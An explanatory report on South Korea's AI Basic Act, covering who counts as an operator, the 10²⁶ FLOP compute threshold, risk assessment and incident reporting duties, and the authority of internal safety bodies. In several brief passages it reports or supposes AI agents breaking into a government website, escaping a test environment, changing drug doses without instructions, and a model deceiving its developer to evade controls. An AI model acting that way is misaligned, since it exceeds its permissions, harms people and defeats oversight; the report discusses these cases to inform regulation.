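# South Korea's AI Basic Act and the internal safety governance of AI developers

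## What the Act is, whom it covers and what authority inside a company means

South Korea's AI Basic Act supports the country's AI industry and places duties on companies that build AI or offer services based on it. Its full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

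Some of these duties concern how a company judges the safety of its own AI. Large developers had written their own safety rules before any Korean law required them. SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, lists the search company Naver alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as firms with voluntary safety frameworks. An internal safety body is a committee, office or officer inside a company that judges the safety of its AI. Because the company can rewrite its voluntary rules, this body has only as much power as the company chooses to leave it, unless the law gives it more.

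### How the Act came about and what it is for

Lawmakers introduced a first AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). A merged version cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in 2024. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) attributes the failure to objections from civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission to a clause that would have let companies release AI first and face regulation later. The next Assembly dropped the clause, merged 19 bills into one and passed the result with support from both main parties, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had urged colleagues to pass the bill and fix its incomplete parts by amendment.

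Article 1 sets out the Act's two aims, to promote the industry and to establish trust in AI. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while "strengthening national competitiveness". *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawmakers put the share of the text devoted to promotion at 80 to 90 per cent. Articles 31 to 36 contain the duties on companies.

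The first amendment to the Act, promulgated on 20 January 2026, took effect in two stages. The part in force since 22 January reorganised the presidential council on AI and added support for specialised staff. The part in force since 21 July covers public procurement, help for groups with poor access to AI, and research institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Neither stage changed developers' safety duties. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that parliament had left the rules and penalties as they were, and the new articles (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3) in the official English table of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) are all in the chapter on industry.

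Two later proposals are easy to confuse with the July changes. A bill of 8 July 2026 would exempt editing tools and cultural products from some labelling, but Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026) records only its introduction. The Cabinet approved a further amendment on 13 October, which also leaves the safety duties unchanged. From April 2027 it will require those who build training data in government projects to share the data through a public platform, according to 이 in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.

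### Four layers of rules

To learn its duties, a company has to read four kinds of document. The Act, passed by parliament, creates the duties. The enforcement decree, a presidential decree, fills in thresholds and procedures. A notice (*gosi*) is a ministerial rule on how companies are to carry out a duty, issued where the Act delegates that task to the minister. A guideline gives MSIT's own interpretation. The Act, the decree and any notice in force bind companies, but guidelines do not. Park points out that guidelines do not bind the courts either, so a judge may interpret an article differently from the ministry.

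Article 32, on the safety of the most heavily trained AI, is an example of how the layers work together. Its first paragraph requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, and to set up a system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. The article leaves the amount of training that triggers these duties to the decree. Its third paragraph requires the minister to set the methods of compliance, and the form of the report to MSIT, by notice. MSIT then published a safety guideline explaining these rules.

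Because the Act delegates details to lower-level documents, a duty can be in force while its details remain unsettled. The obligation in Article 32 began on 22 January 2026 for any company that met the tests in the decree, regardless of how much the lower-level documents had settled about method. Companies also had hardly any time to prepare. MSIT had planned a draft decree for June 2025 but published it in September. The final decree came out on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, and the guidelines followed a day later. Lee cites a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI startups felt unready to comply. Respondents had an interest in a delay, but they also answered before a final decree existed.

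For an internal safety body, it matters whether a requirement is in the law or only in ministry guidance. Andrew Eichen, in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that MSIT's guidance calls for risk assessors who are independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Article 32 contains no such requirement. If the requirement appears only in the guideline, a company that leaves risk assessment to its developers goes against the ministry's advice but does not break the law by doing so.

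### Who counts as an operator

The duties apply to "AI business operators", a term that covers companies, other organisations, individuals and public bodies in the AI business. An operator is a developer, a deployer or both.

A developer, such as Naver, makes AI and provides it to others. According to Eichen, MSIT interprets development to include any modification that significantly affects how the system performs, and may treat a company that commissions AI from a contractor as the developer if the company controls the design closely enough.

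A deployer offers products or services that use a developer's AI. Park's example is a startup that resells another firm's hiring software to employers. A deployer that fundamentally changes the AI it received also becomes a developer and takes on both sets of duties.

The line between a deployer and a user is harder to draw. The Act defines users as those who receive AI products or services, and Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, notes that the Act places no duties on them. In Park's example, an employer buys the hiring software from the startup and uses it to screen applicants. Under the European Union's AI Act, that employer would be a deployer with its own duties. MSIT's guideline treats the employer as a user, whom the developer and the reseller must protect, and barely provides for the job applicant. The guideline also leaves out companies that use AI internally and those that sell only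 AI output.

Park thinks the ministry has misread the Act. He argues that the phrase "by use of" in the definition fits the employer better than the reseller, and that lawmakers who took the EU law as their model probably meant the same by it. Park has a stake in the debate because he works with the presidential council that wants the Act amended and chaired the group whose draft served as a prototype for its proposals. But his textual argument is serious, because a court could adopt it. The uncertainty has also outlasted the law's first months. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported that the lawyer Kang Ji-won was still complaining on 16 November 2026 that it was unclear who bears which duties.

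If MSIT is right, a hospital or bank that merely uses AI bought from others is not an operator, so its risk committee gains nothing from these duties. If Park is right, the law reaches many such committees. Below, *deployer* has MSIT's narrower meaning.

Foreign companies are also operators if their AI affects users in Korea, and larger ones without an office there must appoint a domestic representative. The Act does not cover national defence and security.

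### Three regulatory tracks

An operator's duties depend on the kind of AI and how it is used. The Act sets out three groups of duties, and more than one can apply to the same product.

| Track | What triggers it | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | A product or service that uses generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, or high-impact AI | Deployers |
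| Article 32 duty | AI that meets all three tests in the decree: at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, state-of-the-art technology, and a possible broad and serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | Developers |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed field, such as health care, energy, hiring or lending, where the AI may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Developers and deployers, with different shares of the work |

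The Article 32 duty applies to AI based on how a developer trained it and what it might do. This report calls such AI "covered AI". The high-impact category depends instead on how AI is used, so a modest model that ranks loan applicants can be high-impact even if it is far below the training threshold.

The transparency track gives internal safety bodies little to do, because the work is for product designers and lawyers and does not require anyone to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. Deployers must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces. For ordinary output, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the user also gets one visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, video and sound need a label that people can plainly recognise. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious or purely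 internal.

### The public bodies

Companies will deal with MSIT. It receives the reports under Article 32, confirms on request whether a system is high-impact, investigates, and issues corrective orders and fines, although it is holding off on most investigations and fines for at least the first year. The part of the ministry that handles AI policy grew out of the old telecommunications regulator. Park traces the Act's concern for users to this history, because a telephone company owes its users a service, whereas a safety law would protect anyone the technology might harm.

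The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy sets national policy and coordinates the ministries. It does not police companies, but it influences how the Act changes. In its action plan, final since February 2026, the council told MSIT to prepare amendments that would divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, and would protect affected people instead of users. On 6 November 2026 the council adopted a common standard for AI legislation, after members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mention AI. Ministries are now to consider amending the Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. New safety duties for developers are therefore more likely to come through amendments to the Act than through a separate statute.

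The Korean AI Safety Institute studies the risks of AI and works with counterparts abroad. The government founded it in November 2024, a month before the Act passed, and Article 12 now gives it a legal basis. MSIT assigned the institute to draft the safety guideline for covered AI, so its researchers have helped shape what the ministry expects of developers. The power to give companies orders remains with MSIT rather than the institute.

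### Four questions about formal authority

Formal authority, in the sense that matters here, is a written power to decide or block something, such as the release of a model. It differs from influence. A chief executive may follow a safety officer's advice every time, and the officer still has no formal authority if the executive is free to ignore it next time. Four questions bring out the difference for any internal safety body:

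- Can it block a release?
- To whom does it report?
- Can management remove its members for an unwelcome decision?
- Does it have the information and staff to judge?

Authority inside a company mainly means the power to block a release, and it depends heavily on how the company's rules are worded. A committee that "reviews" a model before launch may have no power to stop the launch. If the chief executive can overrule the committee, the chief executive makes the final decision, though a duty to record the reasons would at least make overruling awkward. The rules should also define what counts as a release, because a veto over new models does little if the product team can add new tools to an old one without the committee's approval.

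The reporting line determines who hears bad news and who can suppress it. A risk officer who reports to the head of product brings objections to the person with the most to lose from a delay. Direct access to the board would at least let the officer make sure the directors know about those objections.

Protection from removal matters most for a body that can veto decisions. If the chief executive can dismiss its members at will, they may never dare to use the veto. A fixed term, or a rule that only the board can dismiss them, reduces that risk. Pay and promotion can influence members in the same way as the threat of dismissal.

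How useful a committee's judgment is depends on its information and staff. A committee that meets four times a year and sees only slides from the development team can assess only what that team presents. To do better, it needs the test results, the record of incidents, and people with the skill and time to run their own checks.

Article 32 answers none of these questions directly. It places its duties on the operator, meaning the company as a whole, and mentions no committee or officer. Article 28 provides for private AI ethics committees, but as a form of self-regulation. The guideline comes closer, since it advises that independent risk assessors should not report to the teams whose work they assess. But this does not give the assessors the power to stop a release, and a company could follow the advice fully while leaving every launch decision to the head of product.

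## Deciding whether a model falls under the high-compute safety duty

Article 32 gives an internal safety body work to do only if the company's AI meets all three tests in the enforcement decree. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes tests of compute, technology and risk:

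- Compute: training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers.
- Technology: the developer built the AI, and runs it, with the most advanced AI technology.
- Risk: the AI could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

ZDNet Korea, a technology news site, gave the same three conditions on 14 November 2026 and stressed that they apply together.

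Other summaries describe the duty's scope less accurately. Baker Botts, an American law firm, wrote that the September 2025 drafts covered systems above the compute threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. On that reading, MSIT could apply the duty to a much smaller model by designating it, which the three tests do not allow. BSA lists all three tests but, a page later, treats any AI above 10²⁶ FLOP as covered. This mistake may come from the Act itself, since Article 32 mentions only the amount of training compute. The other two tests are in the decree, so the government can change them without going back to the National Assembly.

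The technology test is relative to the current frontier, so a model at the frontier this year may be well behind it in two years, even though its training compute never falls. Its developer could then argue that the duty has lapsed.

The risk test is stricter than the one for high-impact AI, because the possible effect has to be broad as well as serious. A faulty medical device that endangers a few patients could be high-impact AI and still not meet this test. A threat to any one of life, safety or basic rights is probably enough, since the draft notice on Article 32 defines risk in terms of "life, body, or fundamental rights", although BSA's English wording joins the three with "and". Basic rights are also broad. BSA notes that the constitution protects privacy, expression, property and the choice of occupation. A chatbot with millions of users could affect several of these, so how much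 the test excludes depends on how serious an effect has to be.

### Who applies the tests

The developer has to apply the tests first, because a model can fall under the duty even if MSIT has not named it. The developer also holds the training records, so nobody else can count the operations as accurately.

The technology and risk tests require judgement, and an earlier draft of the decree would have left more of it to the ministry. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, Article 23(1) of that draft combined the compute threshold with criteria that the minister would publish, taking account of the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. Developers could have used those criteria to tell whether their models fell under the duty. The decree now in force states the conditions in general terms and leaves developers to interpret them.

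An unsure developer can ask the support desk that MSIT opened when the Act took effect. The Korea Herald reported that the desk helps companies work out whether their systems fall within the law, but its answers are only advice. For high-impact AI, Article 33 lets a company ask the ministry for formal confirmation, but Article 32 contains no such procedure. If MSIT later disagrees with a developer's reading, a court may have to decide.

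Because companies assess their own models, it also matters who inside the company does the assessing. If the head of product decides that a new model poses no "broad and serious" risk, the company will treat Article 32 as irrelevant, and its safety committee may never consider the question. If the committee had written power to decide whether a model meets the tests, it would have a say before any other part of the duty began, but the company would have to give it that power.

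### Counting the operations

The decree sets its compute threshold as a total number of operations, but people often misread it as a speed because the abbreviations are so similar. FLOP, or FLOPs in the plural, is a number of operations, while FLOPS usually means operations per second.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ total operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer with 1,000 of the same chips would need almost eight years. If the threshold were instead a speed of 10²⁶ operations per second, Article 32 would cover nobody, because even the larger data centre would fall short by a factor of 2.5 million.

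Outsiders seldom have records of chips and running time, so they usually estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6 in the formula.

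The formula uses active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses 33 billion per token, the correct figure is 33 billion. Using 500 billion would overstate the result about fifteenfold.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion | 10 trillion | 1.98 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
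| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 99% |
| 500 billion | 34 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 102% |

The model in the top row reaches one fiftieth of the threshold. Its developer would have to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on about 505 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A company at that scale does not need a precise count. For the two models at the bottom, a 3 per cent difference in training data determines whether a model crosses the threshold. The formula is not that exact, because it covers only the main training run and leaves out some of the operations that a computer performs.

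A developer near the compute threshold therefore has to know which method MSIT will accept. Baker Botts reports that the draft safety guideline of September 2025 offered three: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical one, and a calculation from hardware logs. These methods can give different totals. For example, logs may include runs that crashed or were abandoned, which the formula ignores.

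The date on which training compute is counted also matters, and Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) notes that the draft guideline addressed it. A model with 500 billion active parameters crosses the 10²⁶ threshold after about 33.3 trillion tokens. If its developer plans to use 34 trillion, 98 per cent of the training is over by then. A safety committee that waited until the model crossed the threshold would have almost no chance to influence how the company trained it, so the committee would do better to work from the training plan.

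### Fine-tuning and shared responsibility

In August 2026, companies were commenting on a draft notice that would make the counting rules binding. Under Article 3 of the draft, as BSA describes it, developers would count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). They could leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities.

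Article 3 also places the duty on the developer of covered AI and on any AI business operator that turns an AI into covered AI through a "substantial modification". That operator takes on the entire Article 32 duty.

Suppose one company trains a base model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, and another company trains it further with 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. If the further training is a substantial modification and the AI also meets the technology and risk tests, the second company bears the whole safety duty, even though it did less than a tenth of the training. The first company has no duty under Article 32 because its own model stayed below the threshold.

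The result may depend on which compute the second company excludes. If it can show that 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its training was used for failed experiments that improved nothing, the total drops to 9.9 × 10²⁵ and neither company is covered.

BSA objects that the draft defines neither "substantial modification" nor "substantial contribution". BSA's own Korean text, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), illustrates the difficulty by calling the modification *siljiljeok* (substantive) but also describing the operator as changing the AI *sangdanghage* (considerably). Further training could be considerable in length but leave the AI much as it was, or be short and still remove its safeguards.

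BSA also worries that companies could trigger the duty by fine-tuning, which many of them do routinely. This is unlikely on compute alone. Fine-tuning a model with 500 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of the threshold, so the base model would already have to be just below the threshold. The second company in the example above differs from an ordinary customer because its further training alone used five times the compute of the whole model in the top row of the table.

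The worry is stronger when the base model is already above 10²⁶ FLOP but does not meet the risk test. A company might adapt the model to run part of the electricity grid with very little extra training. If the change creates a risk of broad and serious harm, the AI meets all three tests, and on BSA's account of Article 3, the company that adapted it could bear the full duty. A definition of substantial modification based only on compute would not cover this case.

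BSA's strongest objection is that fine-tuning another company's model does not give a developer access to the original training data, design, test results or known weaknesses. The developer may not even know how much compute the original developer used, in which case it cannot tell whether its own training has pushed the total over the threshold. BSA wants the duty of such a company limited to the risks that its own changes create. It also asks that the original developer not be held automatically responsible for what others later do to its model.

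Both requests would reduce the burden on BSA's members, but if both were granted, nobody in the example would have to assess the risks that arose in the first 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A better solution might be to require the original developer to give the second company its test results and compute figures. Until the rules require this, the second company's safety committee depends on whatever information its employer negotiated in the contract.

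BSA also asks MSIT to confirm that the duty applies to models rather than systems. A model is the underlying technology, whereas a system combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use, such as a translation app. One model may be used in hundreds of systems. Compute is a property of the model, which supports BSA's reading. But Article 32 refers to AI systems, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a critique by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Risk also depends partly on the system. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's network. If MSIT adopted BSA's reading, it would still have to explain how a developer should judge a model's risk apart from its uses.

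### Why MSIT thought no model qualified

The Korea Herald, covering a ministry briefing on 20 January 2026, reported that the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. This is easy to accept for a model the size of the one in the table's top row, but harder to accept for the largest foreign models, because outside estimates put the training compute of some of them at several times 10²⁶ FLOP.

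Generous counting rules would hardly help a developer whose model is well above the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to exclude more than two thirds of its training compute to get below the threshold, and one that used 5 × 10²⁶ would have to exclude more than four fifths. No developer could plausibly claim that so much of its training contributed nothing.

The outside estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, because they often rest on guesses about how many chips a developer used and for how long. MSIT may have declined to treat a model as above the threshold until its developer confirmed the figure. In that case, the January statement reflects what MSIT could verify, and a single disclosure by a developer could overturn it.

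MSIT may instead have accepted that some models passed the compute test but thought they failed another. The technology test cannot have excluded all of them, because some models are always the most advanced, so the risk test must have excluded those. MSIT would then have to read "broad and serious" so strictly that even the leading models of January 2026 fell short, and the 10²⁶ figure would matter much less than it appears to.

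The Korea Herald's account slightly favours the explanation based on unconfirmed figures. It describes the Korean approach as relying on technical thresholds, such as cumulative compute, that only a very limited set of advanced models would reach. It does not mention a finding that the largest models posed too little risk to qualify. But the report is brief, and the ministry may have had both reasons.

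In either case, the statement reflected what officials believed about the models of January 2026, and it does not exempt any developer. Events since then have made a strict reading of the risk test harder to defend. ZDNet Korea reports that in September OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a government website. A developer would now have to consider this kind of evidence, although one intrusion does not prove a risk of broad harm. A foreign developer that knows its own model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train cannot safely rely on what officials believed in January.

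If Korean companies' models were all outside the duty, as the government thought, their safety committees had no legal work to do under Article 32 on the day it took effect.

### The dispute over compute as a trigger

ITIF would drop the compute threshold. It argues that compute measures the resources that went into a model rather than the effects of using it, and cites Stanford researchers who found that compute does not reliably predict a model's abilities or risks. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute. A threshold set for large language models may miss powerful image-recognition models, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. A small amount of fine-tuning or training on human feedback can greatly increase a model's impact. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as chips and training methods improve.

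ITIF was writing about the draft decree of September 2025, and the other two tests address part of its criticism. If cheaper chips let dozens of companies pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the technology test can exempt those behind the frontier, and the risk test can exempt harmless models. But additional tests can only exempt models, so they cannot bring in a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however advanced it is. Such models will become more common as more efficient training methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same level of ability.

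The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate compute from its training plan, before the model exists and before anyone knows what it can do. A threshold based on ability would track the danger more closely, but someone would first have to test the model to find out whether the duty to test it applied. A high compute threshold also spares small companies a legal inquiry, since they can easily tell that they are far below it. Newsis, a Korean news agency, describes the approach as a "risk line", where the law leaves most AI alone and adds safety duties for systems that cross the line.

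ITIF proposes replacing the threshold with a system in which the Korean AI Safety Institute tests AI after companies deploy it. The institute would examine systems in sectors such as health care and finance, track failures and publish its findings. This would catch problems that appear only in real use, including those in models trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but only after people had been exposed to them. The institute would also need a way to choose which of the many systems to test first.

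Korea could use both methods. A compute threshold can identify in advance a few developers that should assess their models before release, while tests of AI in use can find dangerous models that the threshold misses. ITIF's objections are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but weaker reasons to abolish the threshold. Replacing the threshold with tests of AI in use would leave a company's safety committee without a legal duty to cite before launch, when a decision to delay would do the most good.

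In March 2026, MSIT set up a working group on improving the Act. BSA, a participant, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. If the group keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and all three tests, a Korean developer could build a more capable model each year through better methods and never come under Article 32.

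## Assessing risks and reporting results and incidents for covered AI

Article 32 of the Act requires a developer whose model meets all three tests to assess and reduce the model's risks, run a risk management system for safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. Shin & Kim includes these duties among the matters that the minister may investigate.

Article 32 does not set a date for submitting results, define a safety incident or specify when a risk is low enough. The developer must submit its results but does not need approval to release its model. Unless MSIT intervenes, any decision to hold back a dangerous model therefore has to come from inside the company.

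### Two drafts of the safety notice

The notice under Article 32 would fill some of these gaps, and MSIT has circulated two drafts of it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* dates the first draft to 8 September 2025, together with the draft decree, while Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) dates the draft notices and guidelines to 17 September. Formal consultation on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. MSIT finalised the decree and five guidelines in January 2026, but Chambers' account of that package mentions no final safety notice.

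The second draft, titled Notice on Methods for Implementing the AI Safety Assurance Obligation, was open for comment in August 2026. When BSA commented on 24 August, the only rules on Article 32 were the Act, the decree and non-binding guidelines, so MSIT had no safety notice in force seven months after the duty began. BSA asked the ministry to wait until its working group finished reviewing the Act, because companies would otherwise build procedures for rules that might soon change. BSA also complained that the draft did not explain how it would fit with the existing guideline.

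It is unclear whether MSIT has since issued a final notice. On 14 November ZDNet Korea described the duty based on the Act and the decree, without mentioning a notice. A short news article might leave one out, but no evidence shows that a final notice existed by December 2026. If MSIT has not issued one, a developer covered by Article 32 has to choose its own method, with the guideline as advice, and the deadlines in the drafts are only proposals.

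According to Baker Botts' summary, the 2025 draft set four deadlines for sending results to MSIT: three months after confirmation that the AI was covered, one month after a material change or a new risk, seven days after a serious incident, and once a year after the first submission. The August 2026 draft replaced the seven-day rule with three separate incident reports. BSA's comments deal with Articles 2, 3 and 8 of the August draft and mention no dates for routine results. MSIT may have dropped the other deadlines or kept them in a form BSA did not object to. The second seems more likely, because the Act delegates the submission of results to the notice, and a notice without dates would leave much of that process unspecified.

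The one-month rule would be the most useful of the routine deadlines to a safety committee. If a developer gave its model access to customers' payment systems, someone would have to judge whether that was a material change and, if so, report it within a month. The three-month rule would be less useful before a launch. If a developer confirmed on 1 March 2027 that its model was covered and released it on 1 April, its first results would be due on 1 June, after the public had used the model for two months.

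### What each step involves

| Step | The Act (binding) | August 2026 draft notice (binding only once issued) | Safety guideline (advice only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks | Required throughout the life cycle | Defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm | Methods for each task, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses; independent assessors |
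| Monitor safety incidents and respond to them | Requires a risk management system | Defines a safety incident and requires three reports on each one | Good practice for monitoring and for handling incidents |
| Submit results | Requires submission to MSIT | Dates for routine results unconfirmed | How to document results, what evidence to provide and how to file it |

Most of the guideline column comes from Baker Botts' and Bae, Kim & Lee's accounts of the September 2025 draft. The advice on independent assessors comes from Eichen's article on MSIT's guidance. MSIT revised the guidelines over about four months before finalising them. Chambers reports that the transparency guideline changed most, so the safety guideline probably kept its main outline.

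A model's life cycle starts before training, when the developer can decide which data to leave out and which dangerous abilities to look for. The developer can then test unfinished versions during training, have a red team attack the model before release, and monitor how people use it afterwards. A safety committee that looked at a model only in the week before launch would miss most of this work, and the company would fall short of the Act unless someone else there did it.

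Assessing risks also means comparing them. Suppose a model gives 20 million medical answers a day and one in a million is dangerous. That makes 7,300 dangerous answers a year, and if one in a hundred of them seriously injures someone, 73 people are seriously injured each year. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year that a terrorist uses the model to kill 20,000 people, which averages two deaths a year. A developer that ranks risks by average harm would probably start with the medical answers, while one that ranks them by the worst possible outcome would start with terrorism. The definition in the August draft includes both likelihood and severity, but BSA's account of it includes no rule for weighing one against the other. Whoever chooses the method inside the company therefore has a large influence on which risks its safety work addresses first.

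Bae, Kim & Lee notes that, on methods, the draft guideline referred to European and American standards so that companies could align their work across countries. A foreign developer could therefore reuse much of the assessment it already prepared for another regulator. It would still have to check for harms specific to Korea, such as dangerous instructions that the model refuses to give in English but gives in Korean.

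For the second step, the developer has to have its risk management system in place before an incident happens. It needs a way to notice faults in its own service, a channel for deployers to report faults in theirs, and people who can act on this information.

For the third step, the draft guideline covered the records and evidence a developer should prepare. The results go to the minister, but Article 32 does not require the developer to publish them. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether a developer's assessment was thorough or whether its safety committee objected to anything in it. California and New York, by contrast, require large developers to publish their safety policies, as ZDNet Korea notes.

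### What counts as a risk and as a safety incident

MSIT changed its definition of risk between the two drafts. In 2025, risk meant the possibility that using an AI system would infringe basic rights or endanger public safety, and Bae, Kim & Lee says it included only technically foreseeable cases. The August 2026 definition, which BSA's Korean filing gives more fully, covers both the likelihood that a person's basic rights or the safety of their life or body will be infringed at any point in the AI's life cycle and the severity of the potential harm.

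The newer definition is broader because it is no longer limited to foreseeable cases and includes dangers that arise before anyone uses the AI. If an AI agent attacked an outside computer during testing, its developer could hardly argue that the danger fell outside the definition because the product was not yet on sale.

The August draft defines an AI-related safety incident as a case in which a malfunction of an AI, or a similar cause, makes a risk real or does serious harm to public safety. The word "serious" applies only to the second half of this definition. Read literally, the first half covers any actual infringement of someone's physical safety or basic rights, however slight. BSA first says that an incident clearly has to meet a high threshold of severity, then warns that companies may have to report merely inaccurate answers. The draft's wording supports the warning more than it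 supports the first claim.

The definition also leaves unclear whether misuse counts as a cause. When a person persuades a model to explain how to make a poison, the model may be running normally. MSIT could treat this misuse as a cause similar to a malfunction, but a developer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Misuse is among the main dangers of highly capable models, so the final notice needs to clarify whether it is covered.

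Near misses probably fall outside the definition. If an agent escapes from its test environment and an engineer stops it before it does any harm, no risk has become real in the ordinary sense. The escape would still be important evidence for a safety committee, because it would show that the test environment was not secure. Since the developer would not have to report it to MSIT as an incident, the committee would learn of it only if the company's own rules required engineers to report near misses.

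### Three reports in sixteen days

Suppose the August draft is in force and a covered AI agent manages prescriptions for 40 hospitals. At 10:00 on 5 April 2027, an engineer at the developer confirms that the agent has changed drug doses without instructions and that a patient is in intensive care as a result. The developer then has 24 hours to report the incident to MSIT. If it reports on the morning of 6 April, its report on first measures is due by 13 April and its final report by 21 April.

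Both later periods run from the date of the first report. BSA's Korean filing is explicit on this point, although its English version could be read as starting the 15 days from the second report. A developer that sends its first report early, on the afternoon of 5 April, therefore brings both later deadlines forward by a day.

On 5 April, someone has to decide whether the event is a safety incident and whether to switch off the agent in all 40 hospitals. If only the chief executive can suspend a product and she is on a long flight, the agent may go on changing doses until she lands. A duty officer with written power to suspend it could do so at once. The company would need such an officer at night and on holidays, because a 24-hour deadline leaves no time to wait for office hours.

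Someone has to send the first report by the next morning, before the company knows the cause. Its lawyers may want to wait for more facts, and its sales staff may worry about the other hospitals. If the safety officer needs both to agree, an argument could use up most of the 24 hours. The company could avoid this with a rule that lets the officer file a report alone and correct it later.

The report due on 13 April covers the developer's first measures, so the developer has to take some by then. During that week, someone needs the authority to restore an earlier version of the agent, warn the other 39 hospitals and obtain records from the hospital where the patient fell ill. Access to those records depends on the contract with the hospital, which the sales team may have negotiated years earlier without consulting anyone responsible for safety.

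The final report must give the cause of the incident, the scale of the harm, the measures taken to remove any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a recurrence. This plan may commit the company to months of engineering work or to retraining the model, so the person who signs it on 21 April needs control over budgets and staff, or quick access to the directors who have it. Someone must also decide whether the agent can return to the hospitals. BSA describes no rule requiring MSIT's approval for its return, so the company could in principle restart the agent before sending the final report.

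Under the 2025 draft, the developer would have had to report within seven days of the incident, or by 12 April if the patient fell ill on 5 April. Under the August draft, MSIT gets its first information six days earlier, and the developer has nine more days to submit the full account. This is a sensible trade when the cause is hard to find.

### Objections to the incident rules and the case for speed

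BSA accepts that developers should report grave incidents but considers the definitions too vague. It asks whether an infringement of a person's "body" has to involve physical harm, and how severely a right must be infringed before a company has to report. The Korean wording, which refers to the safety of the body, suggests physical harm but sets no minimum. Basic rights are harder to deal with because they are so broad. BSA argues that companies in doubt would report too much, so their staff would spend time on paperwork during an emergency and MSIT would have to search through trivial reports for the serious ones.

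BSA would define incidents by specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury or property damage above a certain amount. This would be much easier to apply, but it could leave out basic rights. A model that exposed the medical records of a million people, for example, might injure nobody and damage no property. BSA cites the EU's definition of a serious incident as an example of precision, and that definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It also cites California's definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls outside a test, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been injured. MSIT could draw up a specific list that includes both rights violations and this kind of deception.

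The starting point of the 24 hours is just as unclear. Under the August draft, they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, which could mean when it first suspects one, reasonably believes one has happened or has confirmed it. Suppose a hospital pharmacist had complained about the doses on Thursday 1 April, and the developer's engineers had concluded on Saturday that the agent was probably at fault, before confirming it on Monday. The first report would be due on Friday 2 April, Sunday 4 April or Tuesday 6 April, depending on the reading.

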